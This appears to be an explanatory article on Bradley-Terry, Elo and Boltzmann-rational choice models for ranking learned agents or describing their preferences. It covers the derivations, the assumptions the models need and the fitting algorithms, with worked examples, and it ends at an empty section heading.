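# Boltzmann-rational choice models and Elo or Bradley-Terry scores for comparing learned agents

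## What are Bradley-Terry and Elo scores, and what is a Boltzmann-rational agent?

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of pairwise comparisons, in which one of two competitors wins or a chooser picks one of two options. It gives each competitor or option a numerical score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the probability that one wins or is chosen over the other. Elo ratings, which chess federations publish for their players, are scores of this kind on a different scale. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choice probabilities follow the same equation, with each option's value in place of its score.

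Researchers in artificial intelligence use the equation to rank learned agents against each other or to describe what a single agent tends to choose. A learned agent is a program, such as a game player, maze runner or language model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules.

### Why a win rate is not enough

An agent that wins 90% of its games may be strong, or it may have faced weak opponents. Elo (1978) pointed out in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that a chess player's tournament total reflects only their performance against the opponents in that tournament.

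Counting wins ranks players fairly well when every player meets every other equally often, because everyone has faced nearly the same field. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo discussed this in a German paper of the 1920s, published in English as Zermelo (2001), *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. He wrote that counting wins had worked very well for ranking in such tournaments, but that it "fails completely for broken-off tournaments", where some participants have played more games than others. Data on learned systems are often similarly incomplete. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that machine-learning applications can involve hundreds of thousands of items with only sparse comparisons among them.

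A count of wins also ranks the agents without showing how often the first would beat the third, which someone choosing between those two wants to know. To estimate that, we have to assume a rule that converts two agents' scores into a probability, then find the scores that best fit the recorded results.

### The equation in three forms

The oldest form gives each competitor a positive number, its strength s, and makes the chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths:

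P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in three games out of four. The second form replaces each strength by its natural logarithm, u = ln s, which is the score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The function 1/(1+exp(−x)) is the logistic link. It is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the scores are level and flattens towards 0 and 1 as they move apart. The third form uses log-odds. If p is the probability of winning, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

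ln(p / (1 − p)) = u(A) − u(B)

All three forms are equivalent. Dividing the top and bottom of the first by s(A) gives 1/(1 + s(B)/s(A)). Since s(B)/s(A) equals exp(−(u(A) − u(B))), this is the second form. The odds in the first form are s(A)/s(B), and the logarithm of that ratio is u(A) − u(B), the difference in the third.

The strength form is the easiest to picture, but the logarithmic forms are better for calculation. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who gave the model its name, advised using the logarithms when discussing differences, in a passage quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (Rasch Measurement Transactions). The log-odds form also turns the model into an ordinary logistic regression, so standard statistical software can fit it. Other S-shaped curves can be used in place of the logistic one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) observe in *The many routes to the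 ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the normal curve usually gives very similar fits in practice, and they collect the many arguments that lead to the logistic curve.

The equation uses only the differences between scores, so adding 50 to every score changes no probability. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and whoever fits the model has to choose a reference point. Fang and colleagues explain that the usual choices are to make all the scores sum to zero or to set one competitor's score to zero.

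The Bradley-Terry model also uses few parameters. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own win probability, but the model computes all 45 from nine free parameters. It therefore cannot represent a fact specific to one pair, such as an agent having a trick that works against only one opponent.

### The Elo scale

Elo ratings stretch the scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

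P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400))

Here R is the rating. Since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, one unit of log-odds equals 400/2.303, or about 173.7 Elo points. *Rating formulae for ICCF system 2025* (2025), a document on correspondence chess ratings, divides by the same number to convert Elo points to the natural-logarithm scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, a 200-point lead to 76% and a 400-point lead to 91%. In chess, a draw counts as half a win, so the formula gives an expected score per game. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* also interprets it this way.

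The number 400 is a historical accident. The United States Chess Federation already sorted its players into classes 200 points wide, under a rougher system that Kenneth Harkness devised in 1950. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) reconstruct how 400 followed from that width. A 75% chance of winning means odds of 3 to 1, and 3 is about 10 to the power 0.477. If that exponent is rounded to one half and assigned to a difference of one class, then a tenfold increase in the odds takes two classes, or 400 points. Elo acknowledged that he took the class width and the reference point of 2000 from tradition, and that other numbers would have worked.

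Elo's own system assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of one class (200 points), and treated the logistic curve as an alternative. The two curves nearly coincide. At a gap of one class, the normal curve gives odds of 3.170, and the logistic curve, with 400 points per factor of ten in the odds, gives the square root of 10, or 3.162. They differ slightly at larger gaps, and official chess still uses the older table, based on the normal curve. At a gap of 400 points, the regulations of the World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), give the stronger player an expected score of .92, while the logistic formula gives 10/11, or .91. Expected scores computed from the same Elo gap may therefore differ in the second decimal place between chess and a machine-learning paper.

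### Three agents and two gaps

Suppose that agents A, B and C play 20 games in each pairing, with these results.

| Pair | Result | Share won by the first | Odds | Log-odds | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 15–5 | 75% | 3 | 1.10 | 191 |
| B against C | 15–5 | 75% | 3 | 1.10 | 191 |
| A against C | 18–2 | 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 382 |

Strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C reproduce every result. They give A a 9/12 (75%) chance of beating B, B a 3/4 (75%) chance of beating C, and A a 9/10 (90%) chance of beating C. On the Elo scale, with B at 1500 points, A is at 1691 and C is at 1309. These two gaps of about 191 points describe all three results. If A and C had never played each other, their results against B would have been enough to predict the 18–2 score.

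A's win rate depends on which opponents are counted. It is 75% against B, 90% against C, and 82.5% over all 40 games, while A's score stays 191 points above B's. The scores fit all three results exactly because A's odds of beating B (3) times B's odds of beating C (3) equal A's odds of beating C (9). If A had beaten C only 15–5, its odds against C would have been 3, and no three scores could have fit all three results.

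### Boltzmann-rational agents

The same equation describes an agent that chooses. Give the agent a set of options, each with some value to it. A perfectly rational agent takes the most valuable option every time. People, robots and trained networks do not manage this, and the Boltzmann-rational agent is a standard way to model how they fall short. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it for people whose behaviour a robot observes in order to work out what they want. The probability of choosing option c is

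P(c) = exp(β·v(c)) / (sum of exp(β·v(k)) over all options k)

where v is the value of an option and β (beta) is the rationality parameter. The name comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probabilities of a system's states by a similar exponential rule. Economists and psychologists know it as the Luce-Shepard choice rule.

Beta sets how closely the agent's choices track value. At zero the agent picks at random, and as beta goes to infinity, the probability that it picks the best option approaches 1. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this range, from random to optimal choice, among the model's advantages. If two options differ in value by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when beta is 1 and 95% of the time when beta is 3. For any fixed beta above zero, the agent often picks the worse of two options when their values are nearly equal, but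 seldom when the difference is large.

With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the rule by exp(β·v(A)) leaves

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v(A) − v(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with β·v as the score. A difference of 1 in value is worth 173.7 times beta in Elo points.

The rule also covers choices among more than two options. An agent choosing among three options with strengths of 9, 3 and 1 picks them with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, or about 69%, 23% and 8%. The odds of picking the first over the second are still 3 to 1, as they would be without the third option.

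Choices between options reveal only the product of beta and value, so doubling every value and halving beta leaves each probability unchanged. An agent with strong preferences that chooses carelessly therefore can't be distinguished from one with weak preferences that chooses carefully. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly omits the temperature (the inverse of beta) for this reason, since rescaling the reward has the same effect. Beta can be interpreted on its own only when something other than the choices fixes the values, such as a reward function written by the experimenter. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), methods that infer rewards from human feedback usually hold beta constant, as a measure of the overall noise in the feedback.

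For an agent that acts over many steps, the immediate reward of an action is often a poor guide to its worth. So v is usually replaced with the action-value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes this action now and carries on from there. The rule still describes only imperfect choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality does not model learning or exploration, and so adds a separate assumption that the agent's estimates of value approach the truth over time.

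### Where the equation came from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of pairwise comparisons based on the normal curve. Zermelo's paper, which later writers date to 1928 or 1929, introduced the strength form for chess and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years, and the researchers who revived it may not have known of Zermelo's work, since they did not cite him. Bradley and Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the model from an axiom about choice among any number of options, which links it to Boltzmann-rational agents. That year Arpad Elo, a physics professor, became chairman of a committee reviewing the United States Chess Federation's ratings. The federation adopted his system in 1960, and the World Chess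 Federation did so in 1970.

### Rating agents and rating options

The equation has long been used to rate both competitors and the options people choose between. Bradley's own review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main fields of application. In sports, the scores rate the teams that play each other, while in a taste test they rate the recipes and not the taster's skill.

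The two are easier to confuse with learned agents. When agents compete, each agent gets a score that measures its success against the others and contains no information about what it pursues. The agents may play a game, or a human judge may choose between two language models' answers to the same prompt. Researchers also use the equation to train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model is a network that assigns a number to each answer a language model might give.

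When one agent does the choosing, the options compete and the scores belong to them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then put each agent into new mazes that held two objects, ran 100 episodes for every possible pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Twenty-four objects make 276 pairs, and a Bradley-Terry fit condenses those 276 results into 24 scores for each agent. (Some episodes ended after 200 steps with neither object reached, an outcome that has no place in the two-option equation.)

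Each agent in such an experiment has its own list of scores. If the red cross scores 382 points higher than the black ring on one agent's list, that agent goes to the cross nine times as often as to the ring. This doesn't mean it is better at mazes than an agent for which the two objects have equal scores. The second agent may be indifferent between the objects, or its beta may be low, and we can't tell which from the scores.

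Another difference is that Jeon and colleagues assume people are Boltzmann-rational, so that a robot can infer rewards from what they do, while Brown and Young test whether their agents are. They fit the scores on part of the data and check whether those scores predict the held-out choices. Training rewarded these agents only for reaching a single goal object, so it did not require their choices between unfamiliar pairs to fit on one scale.

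## What must be true of choices for a logistic curve to fit them?

Any two agents fit the Bradley-Terry model, because some difference in scores reproduces any win probability between 0 and 1. The model rules out some sets of win probabilities only when there are three or more agents. Ten agents have 45 win probabilities but only nine free scores, so 36 independent equations must hold among the probabilities. For the 24 objects in Brown and Young's mazes, 253 equations must hold. Nothing in an agent's training guarantees these equations, but they follow from any one of three premises about how choices are made. One premise concerns the set of options, another concerns noise, and the third concerns limited effort.

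### Luce's choice axiom

Under Luce's axiom of 1959, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Adding a third option can make both less likely to be chosen, but only by the same proportion. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The exponential rule follows in a few lines. Take one option, r, as a reference, and let the strength s(i) of any other option be the odds of choosing i over r. Now offer i, j and r together. Whatever the probabilities are,

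P(i)/P(j) = [P(i)/P(r)] / [P(j)/P(r)]

By the axiom, each of these ratios is the same as in a choice between two options, so the odds of i over j are s(i)/s(j) in every set. The probabilities in a set must also sum to 1, which leaves only one possibility:

P(i) = s(i) / (sum of s(k) over all options k in the set)

Writing the strength s(i) as exp(β·v(i)) gives the Boltzmann rule. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) restates Luce's result that the strengths are unique up to multiplication by a constant, and limits the theory to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A trained agent that always takes its best option therefore does not fit the model at any finite β.

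Many data sets contain only pairs. The axiom doesn't constrain these choices, because C is never offered alongside A and B. Instead, we need the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, which means that the log-odds add. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call this condition Luce's Product Rule. They note that it characterises the model for choices between two options, as the axiom does when every possible set is available, but that real data sets typically contain neither all the pairs nor all the sets.

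Additivity of the log-odds is both necessary and sufficient for the Bradley-Terry model to fit pairwise choice probabilities when the scores are fitted freely. If additivity holds for every three options, each option's score can be its log-odds against the reference option, and the difference between any two scores then equals the log-odds for that pair.

### Values plus noise

In Thurstone's 1927 model, the chooser's judgement of each option on each trial is the option's fixed value plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the largest sum. In a game, the sum is a player's performance on the day, and the player who performs better wins. The distribution of the noise determines the curve that relates differences in value to the probability of being chosen or winning.

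The logistic curve arises from the Gumbel distribution (Yellott calls it the double exponential), a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The proof that Yellott gives is easiest to picture as a race. Give each option i a clock that rings at a random moment, with s(i) rings per minute on average. The waiting time for the first ring has an exponential distribution, and minus its logarithm equals ln s(i) plus Gumbel noise. The option with the largest noisy value is therefore the one whose clock rings first. To find the probability that this is option i, multiply the density of its ringing at time t, s(i)·exp(−s(i)t), by the chance that every other clock is still silent, which is the product of exp(−s(k)t) over the others. Summing over all times t gives

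P(i) = s(i) / (sum of s(k) over all options k)

This is Luce's rule again. The derivation needs noise that is independent across options and has the same spread for all of them. Independence can fail harmlessly if a disturbance raises or lowers every option equally. Yellott points out that such a disturbance cannot be detected from choices, because it cancels out of each comparison.

Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, motivates Gumbel noise by extremes. The Gumbel is one of the few distribution shapes that the maximum of many random quantities can approach, so it suits an agent that judges each option by the best of many possible outcomes. Yellott gives a different reason. Suppose someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then between ten identical cups of each. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably not change. Yellott proves that, among models with independent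 and identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of copies.

Pairwise data cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel, however. Yellott shows that at least one other distribution gives exactly the logistic curve for pairs, though its formula is too unwieldy for anyone to choose it as a theory of behaviour. Adding choices among three options leaves the Gumbel as the only possibility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists models with randomly perturbed values as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality, but they differ from it only if the noise is not independent Gumbel noise with a common spread.

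### Gaussian or logistic?

Thurstone tentatively assumed normally distributed noise and suggested that triangular and other distributions might be tried. In Case V, the simplest version of his model, all options have the same spread, and the probability of choosing one option over another is the cumulative normal curve applied to the difference in their values. A third possibility, exponential noise, gives a curve called the Laplace distribution. Given the win rates of A over B and B over C, each curve predicts the win rate of A over C.

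| A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C, logistic | A beats C, Gaussian | A beats C, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| 90% and 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

The predictions are so close that ordinary data rarely separate them. Yellott reports that all three fitted a large set of pairwise choices, published by Dawkins in 1969, very well. The differences are largest for lopsided pairs. In the second row, the logistic curve predicts about 12 losses for A in 1,000 games against C, and the Gaussian curve predicts about five.

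Whether the curve is logistic or Gaussian often makes no difference to the ranking. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) tested interactive data dashboards built by seven language models, with human-made dashboards as an eighth competitor. A judge model compared two dashboards at a time. Scores fitted with the logistic curve, scores fitted with the Gaussian curve and average win rates all put the eight competitors in the same order.

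This test was fairly easy, because counting wins already ranks competitors well when all pairs meet about equally often. The data held 3,325 comparisons, close to the 3,360 in a full round-robin of eight competitors over the 120 tasks. Two curves can also produce the same ranking but different probabilities, which matters for predicting individual results.

### The most random choice for a given shortfall

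Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule without mentioning noise. They start with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for something good enough, and express it as an average reward that falls short of the best available by ε. Many sets of choice probabilities have the same shortfall. Jeon and colleagues select the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p·ln p, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so that the model contains no information beyond the shortfall.

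The calculation is a standard one. Attach a multiplier β to the condition on average reward and a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

−ln p(c) − 1 + β·v(c) + λ = 0

So p(c) is proportional to exp(β·v(c)), where the rationality parameter β is the Lagrange multiplier on the reward condition. This parameter falls as the shortfall grows and is negative for an agent that does worse than random.

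An agent that chooses among options worth 2, 1 and 0 with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 gets 1.62 on average, a shortfall of 0.38 from the best option. An agent that took the best option 81% of the time, the worst 19% and the middle one never would have the same shortfall. The first distribution is the maximum-entropy choice because its entropy is 0.79, against 0.49 for the second. But a real agent may well behave like the second, for example if it either finds the best option or fails completely. Maximum entropy is a reasonable default for a modeller who knows only the shortfall, but it isn't evidence about how the agent chooses.

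This derivation also does not give a single logistic curve for all pairs, even if the shortfall is the same in each. That requires the further assumption that every pair has the same beta. With two options, the shortfall alone determines the probabilities, so entropy has no effect. If the options differ in value by d, the agent must take the worse one with probability ε/d. With a shortfall of 0.1, the agent takes the worse option 20% of the time when d is 0.5, 10% when d is 1 and 5% when d is 2. These rates correspond to betas of 2.8, 2.2 and 1.5.

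*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a related argument by Ortega and Braun, in which the agent starts out indifferent and has to spend effort to find out which actions are likely to be valuable. The effort is measured by the relative entropy between the final and initial action probabilities, and the agent maximises average value minus the effort multiplied by a weight. The solution is the Boltzmann rule, with beta equal to 1 divided by that weight, so beta is the same in every choice if the weight is.

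### Beta and the scale of value

In the noise derivation, probabilities depend on each value divided by the spread of the noise, so beta is the inverse of that spread. This is why we can estimate only the product of beta and value from choices, as Betancourt shows. Observing more choices, whether between two options or among twenty, doesn't separate beta from value, because every probability depends on the same ratio.

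If we assume that two agents have the same values, we can work out the ratio of their betas from their choices, but the choices can't establish that assumption. They don't determine even the sign of beta, because reversing the signs of beta and of every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. An agent that tends towards what it values therefore looks just like one with the opposite values that tends towards what it values least. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Armstrong and Mindermann to make a similar point about people, that even favoring simpler models does not rule out the hypothesis that people act against their own preferences.

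An experimenter who knows the options' values can test not only additivity but also whether the log-odds, plotted against the difference in value, form a straight line through zero with slope beta. If the scores are fitted freely, their spacing can adapt to the data, so the experimenter can test only additivity.

### Conditions on the data

Additivity applies to true probabilities, but observed win rates vary by chance, so we need a statistical test to distinguish a real violation from chance variation. A violation can also have a cause unrelated to the agents' strengths. Suppose the results of A and C against B imply that A should beat C 90% of the time. If A and C play each other on a map where luck has twice the influence, the log-odds halve and A wins only 75% of the time. The model requires the same noise level for all pairs, which in practice means holding every contest under the same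 conditions.

The usual fitting methods also treat the trials as independent. Two programs that play deterministically from the same starting position will repeat the same game, so a score of 100–0 between them contains no more information than a score of 1–0. Dependence is also common, though less extreme, in tests of language models, where many comparisons share a prompt. Wang and Deng therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks rather than single comparisons.

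Scores must also stay constant over time. An agent might choose at random in the first half of an experiment, then learn, and in the second half prefer A to B and B to C with odds of 9 to 1 each. If its choices are additive within each half, a list of scores fits each half exactly. When the halves are pooled, the agent chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 74%. Additivity would require 84% for A over C, so no list of scores fits the pooled data.

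Pooling different people has the same effect. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) model a population of language-model users as a mixture of types, each following Luce's rule with a different reward function. They note that standard training from human feedback assumes that the combined preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. Such a population would also produce the 70–70–74 pattern if half the users were indifferent and the other half had 9-to-1 preferences.

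An option's score must also not depend on its context. Betancourt warns that values may shift with the number of options or the order in which the agent encounters the choices. Errors that always go in the same direction, such as neglecting delayed rewards, violate the assumptions about noise in all of these derivations.

### Weaker conditions

When additivity fails, the results may still be orderly enough to support a ranking. The table lists conditions from strictest to loosest, and each implies those below it. The last column gives win rates that satisfy their row's condition but break the one above.

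| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | Log-odds add up | — |
| Some fixed increasing link | One increasing curve turns every difference in scores into a probability | A–B 90%, B–C 90%, A–C 99.5% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates | A–B 70%, B–C 60%, C–D 60%, A–C 75%, B–D 80%, A–D 85% |
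| Weak stochastic transitivity | Under the same condition, A beats C at least half the time | A–B 84%, B–C 65%, A–C 79% |

All three rates in the second row come from a Gaussian curve with equally spaced scores. A logistic curve that fits the other two rates would predict that A beats C 98.8% of the time.

At least four agents are needed to show clearly that strong stochastic transitivity can hold without a fixed curve from score gaps to win rates. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, C beats D 60%, A beats C 75%, and B beats D 80%. Under any increasing curve, the first two rates make the gap from A to B larger than the gap from C to D. Adding the gap from B to C to both makes the gap from A to C larger than the gap from B to D. A should then beat C more often than B beats D, but here it wins less often. No increasing curve can fit these rates, so switching from logistic to Gaussian would not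 help.

Unequal noise can produce the example in the last row. Suppose the performances of A, B and C are independent and normally distributed, with means of 10, 5 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 4 and 12. The difference between A's and B's performances has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so A beats B 84% of the time. The difference between A's and C's performances has a mean of 10 but a standard deviation of 12.4, so A beats C only 79% of the time. C therefore beats A more often than B does, even though C loses to B about two times in three.

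Weak stochastic transitivity holds despite any such differences in noise, provided that the noise is normal and independent, because the agent with the higher mean always wins more than half its games. The order A, B, C is therefore correct, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the results of A against B and B against C would wrongly predict that A beats C 91% of the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time, weak transitivity also fails, and no order of the three agrees with all the results.

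### Nearly identical options

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom involves a commuter who takes a car half the time and a blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. The commuter is indifferent between the buses, so the odds are even in all three pairs, and the axiom implies a probability of one third for each vehicle. Car use therefore falls from 50% to 33%. Betancourt works through the case for any initial odds and observes that we would expect the new bus to draw riders only from the old one, which here would leave the car at 50% and each bus at 25%. If we start from those shares and withdraw the red bus, the axiom also wrongly implies that some of its riders will switch to the car rather than to the identical blue bus.

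The Boltzmann-rational formula satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives exactly, although Cundy and Filan write that Boltzmann rationality violates it. The commuter's choices violate this condition.

This failure does not show up in pairwise data. All three pairs are at even odds, so additivity holds exactly and a Bradley-Terry model with three equal scores fits without error. The prediction is wrong only when all three options are available at once. Betancourt makes the general point that data from a single set of options cannot show how choices shift when the set changes. A good fit on pairs therefore does not justify using the same scores to predict a choice among more than two options.

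Agents that act over many steps can have many similar options. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the person could have taken. If ten almost identical paths through a maze lead to one object, a single path leads to another, and all eleven have the same reward, the Boltzmann rule assigns the first object a probability of 10/11. The difference comes from the layout of the maze, not from any preference. Betancourt suggests leaving out options that are too similar or using a model in which similar options share some of their noise.

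Near-duplicates can also break additivity within pairs. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a red goal and a blue goal, and we add a third option, the red goal with a coin on the way. The coin is worth very little, but the two red options are otherwise identical, so the agent chooses the one with the coin almost every time. When it chooses between the red goal with the coin and the blue goal, the coin hardly matters and the choice is still close to even.

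Normally distributed noise reproduces this pattern if the two red options share nearly all of it. Suppose the noise on each of the three options has a standard deviation of 1, the noise on the two red options has a correlation of 0.9999, and the coin is worth 0.03. The agent then prefers red plus coin to plain red 98% of the time, but prefers it to blue only 51% of the time. Because plain red and blue are at even odds, additivity would require 98% in both cases. Strong stochastic transitivity also fails, though the weak form still holds. A Boltzmann rule fitted to each pair separately would have a beta more than 100 times as large for red plus coin against plain red as for red plus coin against blue, although the agent and the value of the coin are the same in both.

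## How are ratings computed from results?

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the recorded results most probable. This is possible even when additivity fails and no scores reproduce the results exactly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 15–5. The best-fitting scores put A 131 Elo points above B, and B 131 points above C. They predict that A wins 13.6 of its 20 games against B and 16.4 of its 20 against C, although it actually won 15 of each. The predicted total for A, 30 wins, exactly matches its actual total.

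### The likelihood as a logistic regression

Let p(i,j) be the probability that i beats j, and let w(i,j) be the number of times it did. If the games are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

ln L = sum of w(i,j)·ln p(i,j) over all ordered pairs i, j

A standard logistic regression program can maximise the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The input table has one row per game and one column per agent, with +1 for the agent named first, −1 for its opponent and 0 for all other agents.

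| Game | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A loses to C | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B beats C | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

The program multiplies each column by a coefficient and adds the products. For the first row, this gives u(A) − u(B), so the coefficients are the scores. One agent's score has to be fixed as a reference point. The regression should have no intercept, because an intercept would give a bonus to whichever agent is listed first in each row.

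The log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. If finite scores maximise it, any sound optimisation method reaches the same answer from any starting point.

### Predicted wins equal actual wins

At the maximum, a small change in any agent's score leaves the log-likelihood level. Take one game that agent i wins with probability p. The derivative of that game's log-likelihood with respect to i's score is 1 − p if i wins and −p if i loses. In both cases this is i's result, counted as 1 or 0, minus its predicted chance of winning. If W(i) is agent i's total number of wins and n(i,j) is the number of games it played against j, adding up all of i's games and setting the sum to zero gives

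W(i) = sum of n(i,j)·p(i,j) over all opponents j

Each agent's actual number of wins equals the total the model predicts, so A's predicted wins of 13.6 and 16.4 had to add up to 30.

For a fixed schedule, the ratings depend only on these totals, not on which opponents each agent beat. Suppose instead that A beats B 20–0, B beats C 20–0, and A and C split their games 10–10. The totals are still 30, 20 and 10, so the ratings don't change. The model again gives A an 82% chance of beating C, although A won only half of their games.

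The condition also explains why ranking agents by total wins gives the same order as ranking them by rating in a round-robin where every pair plays the same number of games. If A's rating is higher than B's, the model gives A a better chance than B against every third agent, and a more than even chance against B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and since predicted and actual totals are equal, A must have won more games. Fitting the model also estimates the sizes of the gaps between agents, and when some pairs play more games than others, the order by rating can differ from the order by wins.

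### Zermelo's iteration, step by step

The totals condition has no closed-form solution in general, because each agent's predicted wins depend on everyone else's strength. Zermelo solved it by repeated correction. Writing p(i,j) as s(i)/(s(i) + s(j)) and rearranging gives the rule

new s(i) = W(i) / (sum of n(i,j)/(s(i) + s(j)) over all opponents j)

For the three 15–5 results, every strength starts at 1. A's sum is 20/2 + 20/2 = 20, so its new strength is 30/20 = 1.5. B's new strength is 20/20 = 1 and C's is 10/20 = 0.5. In the second round, A's sum is 20/2.5 + 20/2 = 18, so its strength rises to 1.67. B's strength falls to 0.94 and C's to 0.43. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so each row of the table shows strengths divided by B's.

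| Round | A | B | C | Predicted wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1 | 0.46 | 28.7 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 29.4 |
| 5 | 2.08 | 1 | 0.47 | 29.8 |
| Limit | 2.13 | 1 | 0.47 | 30.0 |

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why no step of Zermelo's rule can make the fit worse. The log-likelihood is hard to maximise directly because each term −ln(s(i) + s(j)) ties two strengths together. The tangent line to this curve at the current strengths lies below the curve everywhere else. Replacing each such term with its tangent line gives a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and is never above it. This function is easy to maximise because each strength appears in its own terms, and Zermelo's rule gives the maximum. A step that raises the simpler function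 must raise the log-likelihood at least as much. Methods of this kind are called minorization-maximization, or MM.

Zermelo's rule is reliable but slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same condition differently:

new s(i) = (sum of w(i,j)·s(j)/(s(i) + s(j))) / (sum of w(j,i)/(s(i) + s(j)))

In the three-agent example, this rule gives A a strength of 2.12 after three rounds, compared with 1.94 in the table. Newman found it faster on every data set tested, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred. The two rules belong to one family, and *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also suggests that Newman's is more efficient.

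Newman's rule needs to update the strengths one at a time. Fang and colleagues report that simultaneous updates can diverge if the agents form two groups and almost every game is between the groups, as happens when new agents play only a fixed panel of reference opponents. For example, if A has won three games against B for each one it lost, the ratio of A's strength to B's should be 3. Starting from equal strengths, simultaneous updates make the ratio alternate between 9 and 1 indefinitely, while updating A first and then B gives 3 in a single round.

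The schedule of games also affects how fast the ratings converge. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) proved that Zermelo's rule and well-tuned gradient descent converge at the same rate up to a constant factor, and that the rate depends on how well the games connect the agents. If only a few games link two groups, the estimated gap between the groups takes many iterations to converge. With a few dozen agents, these differences in speed don't matter much, and Newton's method, which standard regression software uses, is usually the fastest. Its computation per step grows with the cube of the number of agents.

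### Records with no finite answer

If A wins all 10 of its games against B, no finite rating gap fits the results best, because a larger gap always makes a 10–0 record more likely. The probability of that record is about 39% with a gap of 400 points and 90% with a gap of 800.

Hunter states the general condition, due to Lester Ford in 1957. For any division of the agents into two groups, at least one agent in each group must have beaten an agent in the other. The condition fails if an agent is unbeaten or winless, or if the agents split into two groups that never played each other. It also fails when an agent always picks the same object over all others, so the problem is common in experiments on what trained agents choose.

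The usual solution is a prior, an assumption about the scores that the fit combines with the data. Newman's prior treats every probability of beating an average agent as equally likely before any games. For an agent of strength s, this multiplies the likelihood by s/(1 + s)², the probability of one win and one loss against an opponent of strength 1, so it has the same effect as adding those two virtual games for each agent. Another common choice is a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared scores from the log-likelihood and is equivalent to a normal prior.

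These fixes give different finite ratings. If B is the average agent, with its strength fixed at 1, adding a virtual win and a virtual loss to A's 10–0 record makes it 11–1, a lead of 417 points. Adding one virtual draw instead makes it 10.5–0.5, a lead of 529 points. Ten straight wins are better evidence for a lower bound on A's lead than for either number. If A's true win rate were below 74%, which corresponds to a lead of 183 points, it would win ten in a row less than 5% of the time.

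If two groups of agents have never played each other, a prior still produces ratings for both, but no results support comparing ratings across the groups. A ridge penalty, for example, gives both groups the same average score, even if every member of one would beat every member of the other. Comparing the groups requires games between them.

### The Elo update as one gradient step

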